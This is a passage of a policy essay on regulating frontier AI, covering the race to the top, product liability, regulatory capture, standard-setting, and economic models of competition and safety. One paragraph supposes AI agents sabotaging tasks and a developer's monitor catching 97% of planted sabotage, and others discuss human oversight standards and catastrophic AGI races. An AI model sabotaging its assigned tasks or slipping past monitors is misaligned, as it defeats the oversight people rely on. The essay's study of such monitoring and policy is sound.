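Amodei thinks the effect is strongest for the leading company, because it can do more to raise the others' standards. A rival that loses its preferred candidates to the leader has good reason to find out why. But a company has to keep building more capable models to stay ahead, which accelerates the whole field. Amodei admits this tension and says Anthropic has managed it imperfectly.

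Amodei does not think the race to the top is enough. In an earlier essay, excerpted in Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he accepts that research on steering models can have some commercial benefits. But he predicts that the commercial race will make it increasingly hard to focus on the risks of models acting on their own, and he calls legislation "the only solution". So he agrees with Zuckerberg that the market rewards some safety work, but denies that it rewards enough.

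### The reply from liability

Zuckerberg and Huang have a good answer to the problem of third parties, since a victim does not have to be a customer to sue. Others also look to liability. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, told the companies to stop pretending that they need "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, which quotes him, is unsympathetic to Sacks but agrees that liability is a key issue, because it describes the history of the large technology companies as one of externalities that nobody accounted for properly. Stanciuc (2026), in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, reports that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said laboratories can set their own pace but must be held accountable.

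Liability also eases competitive pressure. A court can hold every developer under its jurisdiction to the same rules, so a careful company need not fear that a careless rival will keep all the money it saves by skipping precautions. Liability therefore partly serves the purpose of the common standard that Amodei wants, without anyone having to specify the measures in advance.

Liability can make a safeguard worthwhile for a developer even if it covers only part of outsiders' losses. The safeguard in the earlier example cost $10 million (*c*), spared the developer $4 million (*a*) and spared outsiders $30 million (*b*). If victims recover an average share *t* of their losses from the developer, the developer gains from the safeguard when *a* + *tb* > *c*, which here requires *t* to exceed only 20%. If the safeguard cost $31 million, society would still gain from it, but *t* would have to exceed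 90% for the developer to gain too.

The reply succeeds only if victims can show that a model harmed them and whose model it was, and if the law places enough of the responsibility on the developer instead of the user. Judgments must also be timely and predictable enough to influence developers' current decisions. These conditions are easier to meet for a hacked gym than for harm that many models and users cause together.

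For liability to work, the developer must also be able to pay, which no company could do after a large enough catastrophe. Huang calls the potential liability "incredible", but his answer to the extreme case goes beyond liability. He told Klein that if the laboratories cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", because the harm to humanity would be too great. A responsible laboratory might close itself, but a public authority would need the power to close the others before the damage occurs. Amodei is asking Congress for a power of that kind.

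## The view that safety rules protect the companies that write them

A public authority with the power to close AI laboratories could also protect the largest ones from competition. Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own benefit. A common example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which airlines could fly in the United States. According to Erick Erickson's Patriot Post column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the board approved no new trunk carriers (major airlines) in 40 years.

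Firms can capture a regulator without bribery. A few large firms have a lot at stake in a rule and can pay people to follow every draft, while each customer loses too little to notice and some future competitors do not exist yet. Regulators also depend on the industry for technical knowledge. This dependence is unusually strong in frontier AI because few people outside the leading laboratories have trained a frontier model.

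The critics have a case even if every official is honest. Complying with a safety standard costs money, and it rarely costs two firms the same amount, so whoever chooses the standard also influences which firms can compete more easily.

### How a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why a firm might welcome a rule that it has to pay for. A firm that tries to ruin its rivals with very low prices loses money at first and may never recover it. If it raises their costs instead, it can profit immediately, even if none of them leaves the market. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a mandatory product standard, which "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

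Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals. Each rival sells until the cost of one more unit equals the market price. When a rule raises that cost, the rivals sell less, more buyers turn to the dominant firm, and the price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. If the rule adds *k* to its average cost and *m* to the rivals' cost of one more unit, the condition is

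*m* / (1 + *e* / ((1 − *s*) × *f*)) > *k*

where *s* is the dominant firm's market share, *e* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and *f* is the percentage by which the rivals increase their sales in response to the same rise.

Suppose the dominant firm has half the market and *f* is 1. A rule adds $10 per unit to the rivals' costs and $3 to the dominant firm's. If buyers purchase 0.5% less for each 1% increase in price, the price rises by about $5 and the dominant firm earns $2 more per unit. If they purchase 2% less, the price rises by about $2 and the firm earns $1 less per unit. A rule that raises rivals' costs more therefore helps the dominant firm only if customers also have few good alternatives to buying.

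An audit is mostly a fixed cost. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* notes that most of the early theory concerned costs that rise with output, and extends it to fixed costs. If a $20 million audit programme deters one newcomer that would have taken $100 million a year of the leader's profit, the leader is $80 million better off.

This complicates the earlier argument for common rules, in which a developer gains when the loss it is spared exceeds the measure's direct cost (*a* > *d*). If the rule also brings the developer a profit *g* by burdening its rivals more, the condition becomes *a* + *g* > *d*. If *g* is large enough, a developer could support a measure that prevents no harm. Whether or not the developer profits this way, outsiders see a leading company asking the government to regulate it.

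The model only partly fits frontier AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are roughly comparable in strength, and a rule that costs all three about the same gives none of them much advantage over the other two. Most of *g* would have to come from smaller developers and from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The model also leaves out harm to third parties, the main reason for having a safety rule. Salop and Scheffman allow that customers may be better off at a higher price if the product becomes more valuable to them, as a safer one might.

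### Four critics and their remedies

David Sacks was President Trump's White House AI adviser until March and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reply to Amodei's September essay. Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI can simply agree not to build superintelligence, since they are the frontier. He objected to what they wanted in return, telling them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". If they insisted on their own regulatory framework, he added, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in The Patriot Post).

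Sacks became more specific in October, when Anthropic's draft bill was circulating in Congress. The draft classed a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that as written it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does reach more companies as computing power gets cheaper. But this objection is only to where the threshold is set, and Congress could raise it or update it every year.

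Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, accuses the leading laboratories of wanting to form a cartel. His *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published by Cohere on 13 September, gives two precedents. In the first, the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings in 1975 for its rules on how much capital firms must hold. It recognised three rating agencies and, Gomez writes, never published criteria by which others could qualify. Bond issuers paid the agencies for their ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three recognised agencies, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In the second, European carmakers won an exemption from competition law in 1985 by arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers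 had to control who sold and serviced them.

The rating agencies are the better comparison, because Amodei's plan also relies on outside evaluators whom somebody must choose and pay. The failure Gomez describes is a good reason to let new evaluators qualify and to stop companies from choosing their own examiners, but a much weaker reason to do without evaluation, since investors still needed to know which bonds were risky. Gomez wants guardrails based on scientific evidence and written by a wider group, and he doesn't ask for an end to evaluation.

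Dave Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic. The government would require all developers to do the kinds of testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. In the model's terms, *k* would be close to zero for Anthropic. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned as much as the engineers they check, the money would come from funders with a large stake in the company. If they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron. He proposes government enforcement, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who thinks the agency could do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

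Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao also distrust the companies, and call their request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". But in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), they propose a way to structure talks about safety, rather than rejecting them, until Washington has what they consider real leadership. The Trump administration, whose politics differ from theirs, is also suspicious of the exemption and has called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

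The critics agree on the danger but disagree about the remedy. Sacks wants no new approval process and would rely on product liability, while Karpf wants a stronger regulator. The precedents should worry Karpf as well, because companies can influence rules even when the government writes them. The Civil Aeronautics Board was a government agency, and a government commission limited the number of rating agencies.

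OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to influence AI regulation. The Korean news site iNews24 cites Financial Times figures for spending on lobbying the US federal government in the first half of 2026. OpenAI spent $2.22 million, about double its spending a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, about triple. The Financial Times concluded that both companies wanted to prevent excessive regulation and gain more say over the rules. These sums are small for such companies (Anthropic's is about 0.02% of its revenue in the following quarter), and the totals don't show which rules the companies wanted to promote or block.

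### The steel companies and the plastic pipe

The building trade offers a much clearer case. Electrical wires in large buildings run through tubes called conduit, which in 1980 were almost always made of steel. A company called Indian Head began offering plastic conduit that it said was easier to bend, cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. To sell it widely, the company needed to have it included in the National Electrical Code. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, revises the code every three years. Many state and local governments enact it with little or no change, and many insurers and inspectors insist on it.

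One of the association's expert panels approved the plastic conduit, and the proposal went to the 1980 annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present would decide. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and paid more than $100,000 for their memberships and expenses. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, brought 155 of them, including employees who did not work on electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and how to vote. Few of the recruits had the technical papers needed to follow the meeting, and none spoke to explain their opposition.

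The proposal lost by four votes. In the lawsuit that followed, a jury found that packing the meeting had subverted the association's process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, according to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, and antitrust law triples such awards. Until the lawsuit, the steel companies had spent only a little over $100,000 for a rule that cost one rival millions of dollars. This is very close to the nearly free exclusion that Salop and Scheffman had described.

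Allied Tube argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation. American courts protect firms that jointly petition the government, even for a law that would hurt their competitors. The trial judge applied that protection because the association resembled a legislature, and set the verdict aside. An appeals court reversed that decision, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal in June 1988 by seven votes to two. The Court held that a private association whose members have economic reasons to restrain competition is not a legislature, even if governments routinely enact its code. Allied Tube also could not defend itself by showing that it had obeyed the association's rules.

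Under the ruling, companies are exempt from antitrust law when they lobby Congress for a law that burdens their rivals, but not when they vote on a standard in a private body of competitors, such as the one that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning.

### A bad motive and a good rule

The steel companies may still have been right about the plastic. According to the Supreme Court, in 1980 there was "a scientific basis for concern" that the conduit might burn and give off toxic fumes during fires in high-rise buildings. The courts did not have to decide whether the conduit was safe, because the case was about how the steel companies had won the vote. The government's brief states that a firm may generally give a standards body accurate technical information about the dangers of a competitor's product. Fire officials would have been foolish to ignore such information just because a steel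 company supplied it.

If Anthropic would profit from a rule, that is a reason to check its evidence more carefully, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous frontier models are. Critics often judge the danger on other grounds. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". People who think the danger is small will most naturally explain a call for strict rules as an attempt to gain commercial advantage. But someone who shares Amodei's fears could accept everything the critics say about his company's interests and still want the rules.

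The companies that oppose common rules have commercial interests too. iNews24 reports that Nvidia sells more chips when AI development speeds up, and that Meta, one of Nvidia's main customers, is building an open system for other developers and worries that advance regulation would favour large closed rivals. Cohere presents itself as an alternative for governments and companies that don't want to depend on the United States. It received a "huge" number of enquiries after the US government blocked Anthropic's latest models in June (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*). Gomez's warnings about Silicon Valley help market his company, as Amodei's warnings may help market Anthropic, but both men could still be right.

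### Evidence of a self-serving standard

In the conduit case, the experts had approved the product, and the people who overruled them gave no reasons. A sponsor of an AI standard should therefore say which harm each requirement prevents and publish tests that outsiders can repeat. It matters little who proposed a requirement if independent specialists would set it at roughly the same level.

Lawmakers can also offer the sponsor a version of the rule that removes its commercial advantage. For example, Congress could raise the threshold in Anthropic's draft or pay for small developers' audits. Either change would reduce *g* but leave the largest models as safe as before. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors would lose interest in the rule. An honest sponsor might also oppose exempting small firms, because a small firm can release a dangerous model. But the sponsor should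 then be able to show that models below the threshold pose that danger.

The wording is further evidence, because a self-serving standard is likely to require its sponsor's own method even when others work equally well. A law that copied Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have raised suspicion for this reason. The choice of evaluators could also be self-serving, so the criteria should be public and any organisation that meets them should be able to qualify.

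A sponsor that already follows its own proposal is harder to judge. Following it suggests that the company believes in the measure, but also means that the rule would add little to its burden. Requirements that would impose a new burden on the sponsor are more informative. Erickson's column, most of which he says Anthropic's own model Claude wrote, reasonably points out that liability, unlike the cost of an audit, grows with what a company's products do. The Patriot Post found nothing about product liability in Amodei's September essay. Amodei's November principles, however, would leave companies liable for harm caused by carelessness and require a waiting period at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. Both provisions count against the charge of capture, although they would also burden Anthropic's competitors.

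## The view that technical standards can be set first and economic effects handled by other means

A requirement can burden a company's competitors and still be technically sound. People who hold the fourth view want specialists to judge whether a requirement is sound and governments to address the burden through other policies. They can agree with much of what Amodei says about competitive pressure and much of what Gomez says about companies that write their own rules, because their proposal is mainly about who decides what, and in which order.

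### Measuring a danger

Supporters of this view argue first that the right way to measure a danger does not depend on who profits from the result. Suppose a developer runs a monitor to catch its AI agents sabotaging tasks. Testers plant 1,000 acts of sabotage, and the monitor catches 970. A rival, a customer and a government laboratory that repeat the test should all find a rate of about 97%, even if each hoped for a different one. If the developer made the test too easy, the others can show this by planting acts that are harder to spot.

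Many technical standards answer questions of this kind. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) count "uniform benchmarks and procedures for testing reliability and safety" as technical standards, along with the specifications that let one company's plug fit another's socket.

The argument for setting technical standards first is stronger for measuring how well a safety measure works than for choosing the pass mark. If a monitor misses about 3% of acts of sabotage and faces 10,000 a year, it misses about 300. Engineers can estimate the damage from those, but they can't work out from the test how much damage the public should accept. Somebody also has to choose which dangers to test for, and a company would prefer tests on which its own models do well.

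### Two aims and two tools

The second argument applies Tinbergen's rule of one tool for each goal. Suppose a strict audit costs $20 million a year and three small developers can each afford only $5 million. If the standard is the government's only tool, it must either weaken the audit for everyone or lose the three developers. If it can also pay subsidies, it can keep the strict audit and give each of the three $15 million a year, for a total of $45 million. Public computing power could also help small developers, and competition law can stop the largest ones from abusing their position. Taxpayers would bear the cost of this support, and if the legislature refuses the money, the regulator must again choose between weakening the audit and losing the small developers.

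Tinbergen's rule supports having two tools, but it doesn't guarantee that a government can set the standard first. Suppose safety and access both start at zero points, and the government wants 10 points of safety and 5 of access. Each unit of strictness adds one point of safety and removes half a point of access, while each unit of subsidy adds one point of access. In this case, the government can first set strictness at 10, then use 10 units of subsidy to bring access to 5.

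Now suppose the subsidy brings in new rivals and everyone becomes a little less careful, so that each unit of subsidy lowers safety by 0.2 points. The same choices would then deliver only 8 points of safety. To reach both goals, the government has to work out strictness and subsidy together, which gives a strictness of about 12.2 and a subsidy of about 11.1.

### Safety as a bargaining chip

The third argument is that companies have an advantage when negotiations cover cost. The few companies that bear the cost of a safety measure know how large it is and send people to the meetings, while the people the measure would save from an accident don't know who they are. If a committee may weigh costs against benefits, a company can object that a test is too expensive, and the committee may have only the company's own figures to judge by. If the committee may consider only risk, the company has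 to argue that the danger is small, which outsiders can check. A government can still grant an exemption for economic reasons, but it has to do so openly.

*The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) describes how several governments have recently moved away from setting safety rules separately from their economic effects. Australia proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI in 2024, but has since shelved them. Its Productivity Commission had warned that poorly designed rules could stifle investment. The Commission's case was not only economic, since it also wanted the government to look for gaps in existing law before adding untested rules. Yoo approves of the change, though supporters of separation may see it as giving up safety for growth.

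A separate agency can also come under such pressure. Yoo writes that the British government fired the head of its competition agency in January 2025 for paying too little attention to growth. A government could fire the head of a safety institute for the same reason.

### OpenAI's call for international standards

On 21 September 2026, two days before Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council, OpenAI called on the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier models. OpenAI wants the work to go through national industry bodies and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and to build on the AI safety institutes of ten other countries (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*).

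OpenAI listed three areas for the standards to cover. The first is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research AI systems do on their own inside a company. The second is human oversight, for example when a person must step in at once to check research that AI systems are doing. The third is a common severity scale for reporting incidents, which could be useful immediately. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, reports that American and Chinese officials had just discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such notifications work much better if both sides grade incidents the same way.

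Under OpenAI's proposal, setting technical standards and putting them into law would be separate decisions. The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government could consider the economic effects when deciding whether to make them law. OpenAI compares this to aviation, where countries share technical standards without giving up their own authority.

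OpenAI's condition that the standards must not favour particular companies, countries or business models brings economic effects back into setting them. Suppose the specialists conclude that developers should monitor everything users do with a dangerous model. The developer of a closed model can comply, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, because the model runs on other people's computers. The specialists would have to drop the requirement or favour one business model. OpenAI also has a stake in the measurements. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* says the company intends to build an automated AI researcher, so it would be helping to design the scale used to measure its own project.

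Other OpenAI statements mix the two aims more openly. In July, Altman proposed a forum that would set standards and also make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The same body would handle both safety and access, and use access as a reward.

Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, came closer to this view on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that developers should put certain safety requirements ahead of advances in AI's abilities if they can't have both. But he also asked for a federal law that protects safety "without weakening competition, entrenching incumbents, or driving innovation overseas", and he does not say what should happen if a necessary safeguard would drive out a competitor.

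In the essay that Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, OpenAI specified neither the first threshold for safety checks nor the evidence a developer would need to pass. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to tell when a model has reached a threshold. The first check would examine how well people can monitor the model. Whoever sets the threshold and the required evidence may not consider risk alone, since OpenAI also takes a commercial view of AI development in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

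### Private standards and acceptable risk

Mueller and Yoo, two legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, would rely more on private bodies. They favour voluntary standards negotiated by companies, academics and civil society groups, and point to the success of such standards for the internet, mobile networks and encryption. They call this approach "second-best" because they compare it with existing regulation rather than an ideal. The people who understand a technology best often have interests that differ from the public's, while those who represent the public often lack the expertise, so every arrangement involves a trade-off.

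Their plan only loosely separates decisions about standards from decisions about economic effects. A private body writes the standard and the market determines whether companies adopt it, but nobody is responsible for correcting the economic effects. They also don't aim to keep economic considerations out of the standards, because their ideal system would balance reducing risk against innovation.

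This view is weakest on voluntary adoption. Companies follow a standard for plugs because customers won't buy a plug that doesn't fit. A safety measure that mostly protects people other than the customer doesn't bring in sales this way, so a developer may ignore the standard. Mueller and Yoo concede that voluntary standards may allow a race to the bottom, but think that government support and well-designed institutions can manage the problem.

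Yoo's later essay in a Columbia law review sets out five components of a good AI standard. The standard should specify the performance it requires, what developers disclose about their training data, how they tested the model, how they protected it against attacks, and what level of risk is acceptable. Yoo draws on an existing standard for automated driving. That standard covers seven common traffic scenarios and lists 23 attributes that engineers can verify by inspection and six that only real-world use can demonstrate.

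The first four components are largely technical, although Yoo wants disclosure rules to take account of the burden on developers. Only the fifth deals fully with economics. A model that is 99.999% accurate still errs about once in every 100,000 uses, and Yoo argues that greater accuracy means less innovation. A designer who spent the entire budget on security would have no product and still would not have a completely secure system.

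Yoo judges what is acceptable by a benchmark from the Australian Productivity Commission, which would compare a self-driving car with a competent human driver rather than with a world without accidents. This benchmark is compatible with setting the content of a safety standard separately from its economic effects. If human drivers cause ten serious crashes over some distance and the software causes six over the same distance, the software is safer whatever it costs. Yoo also makes an economic argument, that compliance costs can make an innovation unprofitable, but a regulator could accept the benchmark and deal with those costs through a subsidy.

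The essay also leaves open who should accept the risk. The upstream provider would say what level of risk it considers acceptable, and firms building on its model would judge whether they agree. People outside the transaction, who may suffer most from a failure, would have no part in that decision.

### Supervised standards alongside competition law

In July 2024, American antitrust agencies were investigating deals between AI companies. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) supported the investigations but urged the agencies to make clear that companies could cooperate on safety. It proposed that companies and civil society groups develop standards under government supervision, with continuing oversight that included audits and penalties. Brookings wanted enforcement because it considered a voluntary code only as good as its least compliant participant. One model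 was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which applies a code that the industry developed and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees.

The Brookings proposal is the clearest example of keeping the two decisions separate, since one process would set safety standards while the antitrust agencies protected competition. But Brookings also wanted the market to reward companies that exceed the minimum standards, so safety above that level would depend on what buyers value.

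Brookings also required that cooperation on safety should not affect "prices, output, or competitive intensity". Companies can meet this condition while sharing information about cyberattacks, but not if they agree to delay their models, because a delay reduces output. The condition would rule out some of what Amodei wants from common standards, but it may allow a body that only tests models, like the one Hassabis proposed.

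### Members, money and who is covered

The main objection to setting technical standards first is that even a technical committee needs members, money and a definition of who the standards cover, and each of these affects companies' profits. The people who know frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them, and large companies can afford to send staff to many committees. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* reports that the company takes part in an international committee on AI standards and a consortium led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and that it helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

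Defenders of separation reply that a committee can guard against capture through open membership, balance rules and public review. Mueller and Yoo cite the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's basic protocols and has no formal membership requirement. Anyone can join its mailing lists and meetings. A balance rule limits the share of votes that any one interest can hold, for example to a third. Public review means the committee publishes its drafts and answers objections. Yoo adds that government regulators can be captured too, so the risk of capture alone is no reason to prefer them.

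Open membership is not enough without the other two protections. It let the steel companies pack the 1980 vote on plastic conduit. A limit on the industry's votes could have stopped them, and a duty to give reasons would have made their task harder. But a limit on votes achieves little if the public's representatives can't afford their own specialists.

Public review also has limits in AI, because some details need to stay secret. Yoo notes that a developer who discloses its defences can show attackers how to get past them. Secrecy may also favour established companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* says that the rules for reviewing frontier models are already secret, and that the companies that have read them are the incumbents. Independent specialists could examine the secret parts, but the public would have to trust their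 judgement.

Public money could make a committee less dependent on the industry. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes strengthening CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier safety, and the government could fund it through taxes. But politicians would then control the committee's budget, so they could still put pressure on it.

Who the rules should cover is harder to settle by good procedure. The Next Web objects that OpenAI's preferred rules would become a "compliance floor that a large company steps over" while a smaller one would have to build a department to reach it. Lehane would avoid this by applying the rules only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" that develop the most capable systems. But a company's resources are an economic criterion, and a small developer may one day train an equally dangerous model. A threshold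 based on capability alone would cover that developer too, and the government could then help pay for its audit.

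## Does more competition lower or raise safety? What the economic models show

Paying for a small developer's audit keeps another competitor in the market. Whether this makes AI safer depends on how competition affects safety. Zuckerberg and Huang expect competition to reward careful developers, while Amodei expects it to punish them. Economists have built models that support each view, depending on the assumptions.

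### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers share a market worth 100, in millions of dollars. Each can be careful or fast, and a fast developer skips a safety measure to release its product sooner. If both make the same choice, each earns 50. If only one is fast, it earns 80 and the other earns 20. Being fast also adds a 10% chance of an accident that costs the developer *L* and society 1,000 in all. The average accident cost to a fast developer is therefore *L*/10, and its profits are:

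| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 | 20 |
| Developer is fast | 80 − *L*/10 | 50 − *L*/10 |

Being fast brings in an extra 30 whatever the rival does, so it pays whenever *L* is below 300. Now suppose customers switch less readily, so a fast developer gets 60 and a careful rival gets 40. Being fast then brings in only an extra 10, and the cutoff for *L* falls to 100.

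If an accident costs the developer 200, both developers are fast in the market that splits 80 to 20. Each earns 30 on average, though each would have earned 50 if both had been careful. In the market that splits 60 to 40, both are careful. The safety measure works equally well in both markets, which differ only in how customers behave.

Society would prefer careful developers in either market, because each fast developer causes an expected loss of 100, the value of the whole market. To make developers careful, courts would have to charge them more than 30% of the damage where customers switch easily, but only a little over 10% where they don't.

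### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

In this game a developer cannot test its product while it waits, or learn from a rival's accident. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add both possibilities. Two firms each have an AI product that is unsafe with probability *p*. Each decides whether to release it immediately or spend the first of two periods testing it. A firm selling alone earns 1 per period from a safe product. An unsafe product costs the firm *L* when it goes on sale, and the firm then withdraws it. If both firms sell, each has half the customers, and so half the profit or half the accident cost. But a firm that released a safe product first keeps more than half the customers, a share *k*, when its rival enters in the second period.

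Choi and colleagues concentrate on products so risky that releasing one untested loses money on average in the first period. The expected loss is

*X* = *pL* − (1 − *p*)

If the test catches every unsafe product, the two firms together earn most by waiting. But a firm that goes first gains an advantage in the second period. If both periods count equally, that advantage is worth

*G* = (*k* − ½) × [(1 − *p*)² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)]

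The term in square brackets is the probability that both products are safe. It is included because a head start is worth nothing if the rival has no product to sell. The correlation *ρ* is 0 when the safety of one product is unrelated to that of the other, and 1 when the products are always either both safe or both unsafe.

If *G* is larger than *X*, both firms release untested products, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. If *G* is less than half of *X*, both wait. In between, either outcome can occur, because a firm that releases alongside its rival serves only half the market and so bears only half the expected loss. If both release in this range, each does so only because it expects the other to, which the economists call a fear of missing out.

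Suppose half of all products are unsafe and *L* is 1.2, so that *X* is 0.1. If the first firm would keep 60% of the market and the two products are unrelated, *G* is 0.025 and both firms wait. If it would keep 80%, *G* rises to 0.075, and they may both wait or both release. If the products are also perfectly correlated, *G* is 0.15 and both release at once. Greater correlation makes the race worse because it raises the chance that a firm with a safe product will face a rival whose product is also safe. This matters for AI because many products build on the same few general models.

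Liability helps, but competition changes how much of it is necessary. A firm ignores much of the benefit to its customers as well as much of the harm to outsiders, so making it pay for all the damage could deter useful products. For a single firm, Choi and colleagues derive the best liability as

*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*)

where *D* is the total damage and *C* is the benefit to consumers for each unit of the firm's profit. If consumers gain as much as the firm does, it should pay for half the damage. This rule also aligns two firms with society if they decide together, but not if they compete. In the numerical example, a firm without a rival would wait as soon as *L* exceeded 1. With a rival, perfectly correlated products and an 80% share for the first to release, *L* would have to exceed 1.6 before waiting was the better choice regardless of what the other firm did. Zuckerberg's argument from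 liability therefore needs courts to impose larger payments in markets where being first is more valuable.

Competition can also cause delay when tests are imperfect. Suppose 60% of products are unsafe, a test catches 80% of the unsafe ones, the products are perfectly correlated, *L* is 1 and the first firm keeps 60% of the market. Each firm expects to earn 0.1 if both release immediately and 0.092 if both wait. If only one releases, it expects 0.04, while its rival expects 0.16 because it learns from the result without taking the risk. Each firm therefore prefers to wait whatever the other does, although both would earn slightly more if both released.

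Firms delay out of self-interest, and the delay is bad for them, but it may be good for everyone else. Choi and colleagues show that when the possible damage is large enough and the two periods matter about equally, society is best off if neither firm releases in the first period.

The economic model depends on the firm discovering a fault quickly and withdrawing the product before it does more harm. A developer can switch off its own service, but it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The economic model also doesn't let firms choose how much to spend on safety. To test it, we would need to know how much of the market the first company keeps after a rival releases a similar product, and how often a fault in one company's model also appears in another's. Choi and colleagues cite work by Hagiu and Wright suggesting that one source of first-mover advantage,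 the data a company collects from users, may matter little if others can get the data too or if extra data soon stops improving the product.

### Racing towards a shared catastrophe

If a catastrophe destroyed the whole industry, no company could withdraw its product. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presented an early model of this danger. In the model, teams could give up safety for a better chance of finishing first.

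*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

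The economists also find a critical number of firms above which a firm that achieves AGI can expect to lose rather than gain. Firms still race even above that number.

Firms can keep racing to build AGI even when all of them would be better off if nobody built it. Suppose three firms are racing for a prize of 90, and a catastrophe would cost each firm 100, whether or not that firm raced. If all three race, the chance of catastrophe is 50%, so even the winner, with equal chances of gaining 90 and losing 100, expects to lose 5. A firm that drops out still faces the danger from the other two. If its departure reduces the chance of catastrophe to 45%, it expects to lose 45. If it stays, it has a one-in-three chance of winning and expects to lose only 35, so it keeps racing.

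In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda said that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some AI leaders warn of catastrophe and still invest billions in the technology that might cause it. Bueno de Mesquita added that firms under this pressure may want common rules.

The critical number also determines how extra resources affect safety. More resources always bring AGI sooner. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, extra resources may also make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. When there are many firms, extra resources make it more dangerous. Limits on computing power, which Lifland favours, could therefore delay AGI in a race between two or three companies but make it less safe when it arrives. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then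 supporting those that remain. Zuckerberg, who considers control by a single entity AI's biggest risk, would presumably object to a policy that moves in that direction.

Adding firms doesn't always make competitors more reckless. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) models a different contest, in which danger arises once there are two competitors, but further competitors make everyone less reckless. Polborn also helped develop the AGI model, in which additional firms have the opposite effect.

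The AGI result assumes that a firm entering the race takes a share of a fixed pool of resources, but a newcomer may attract investors who would not have funded the existing companies. A direct test would compare the share of computing power and staff that developers give to safety before and after a serious rival appears. It would be harder to check whether AGI brings an enormous prize to whoever builds it first.

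### A new laboratory with its own computers

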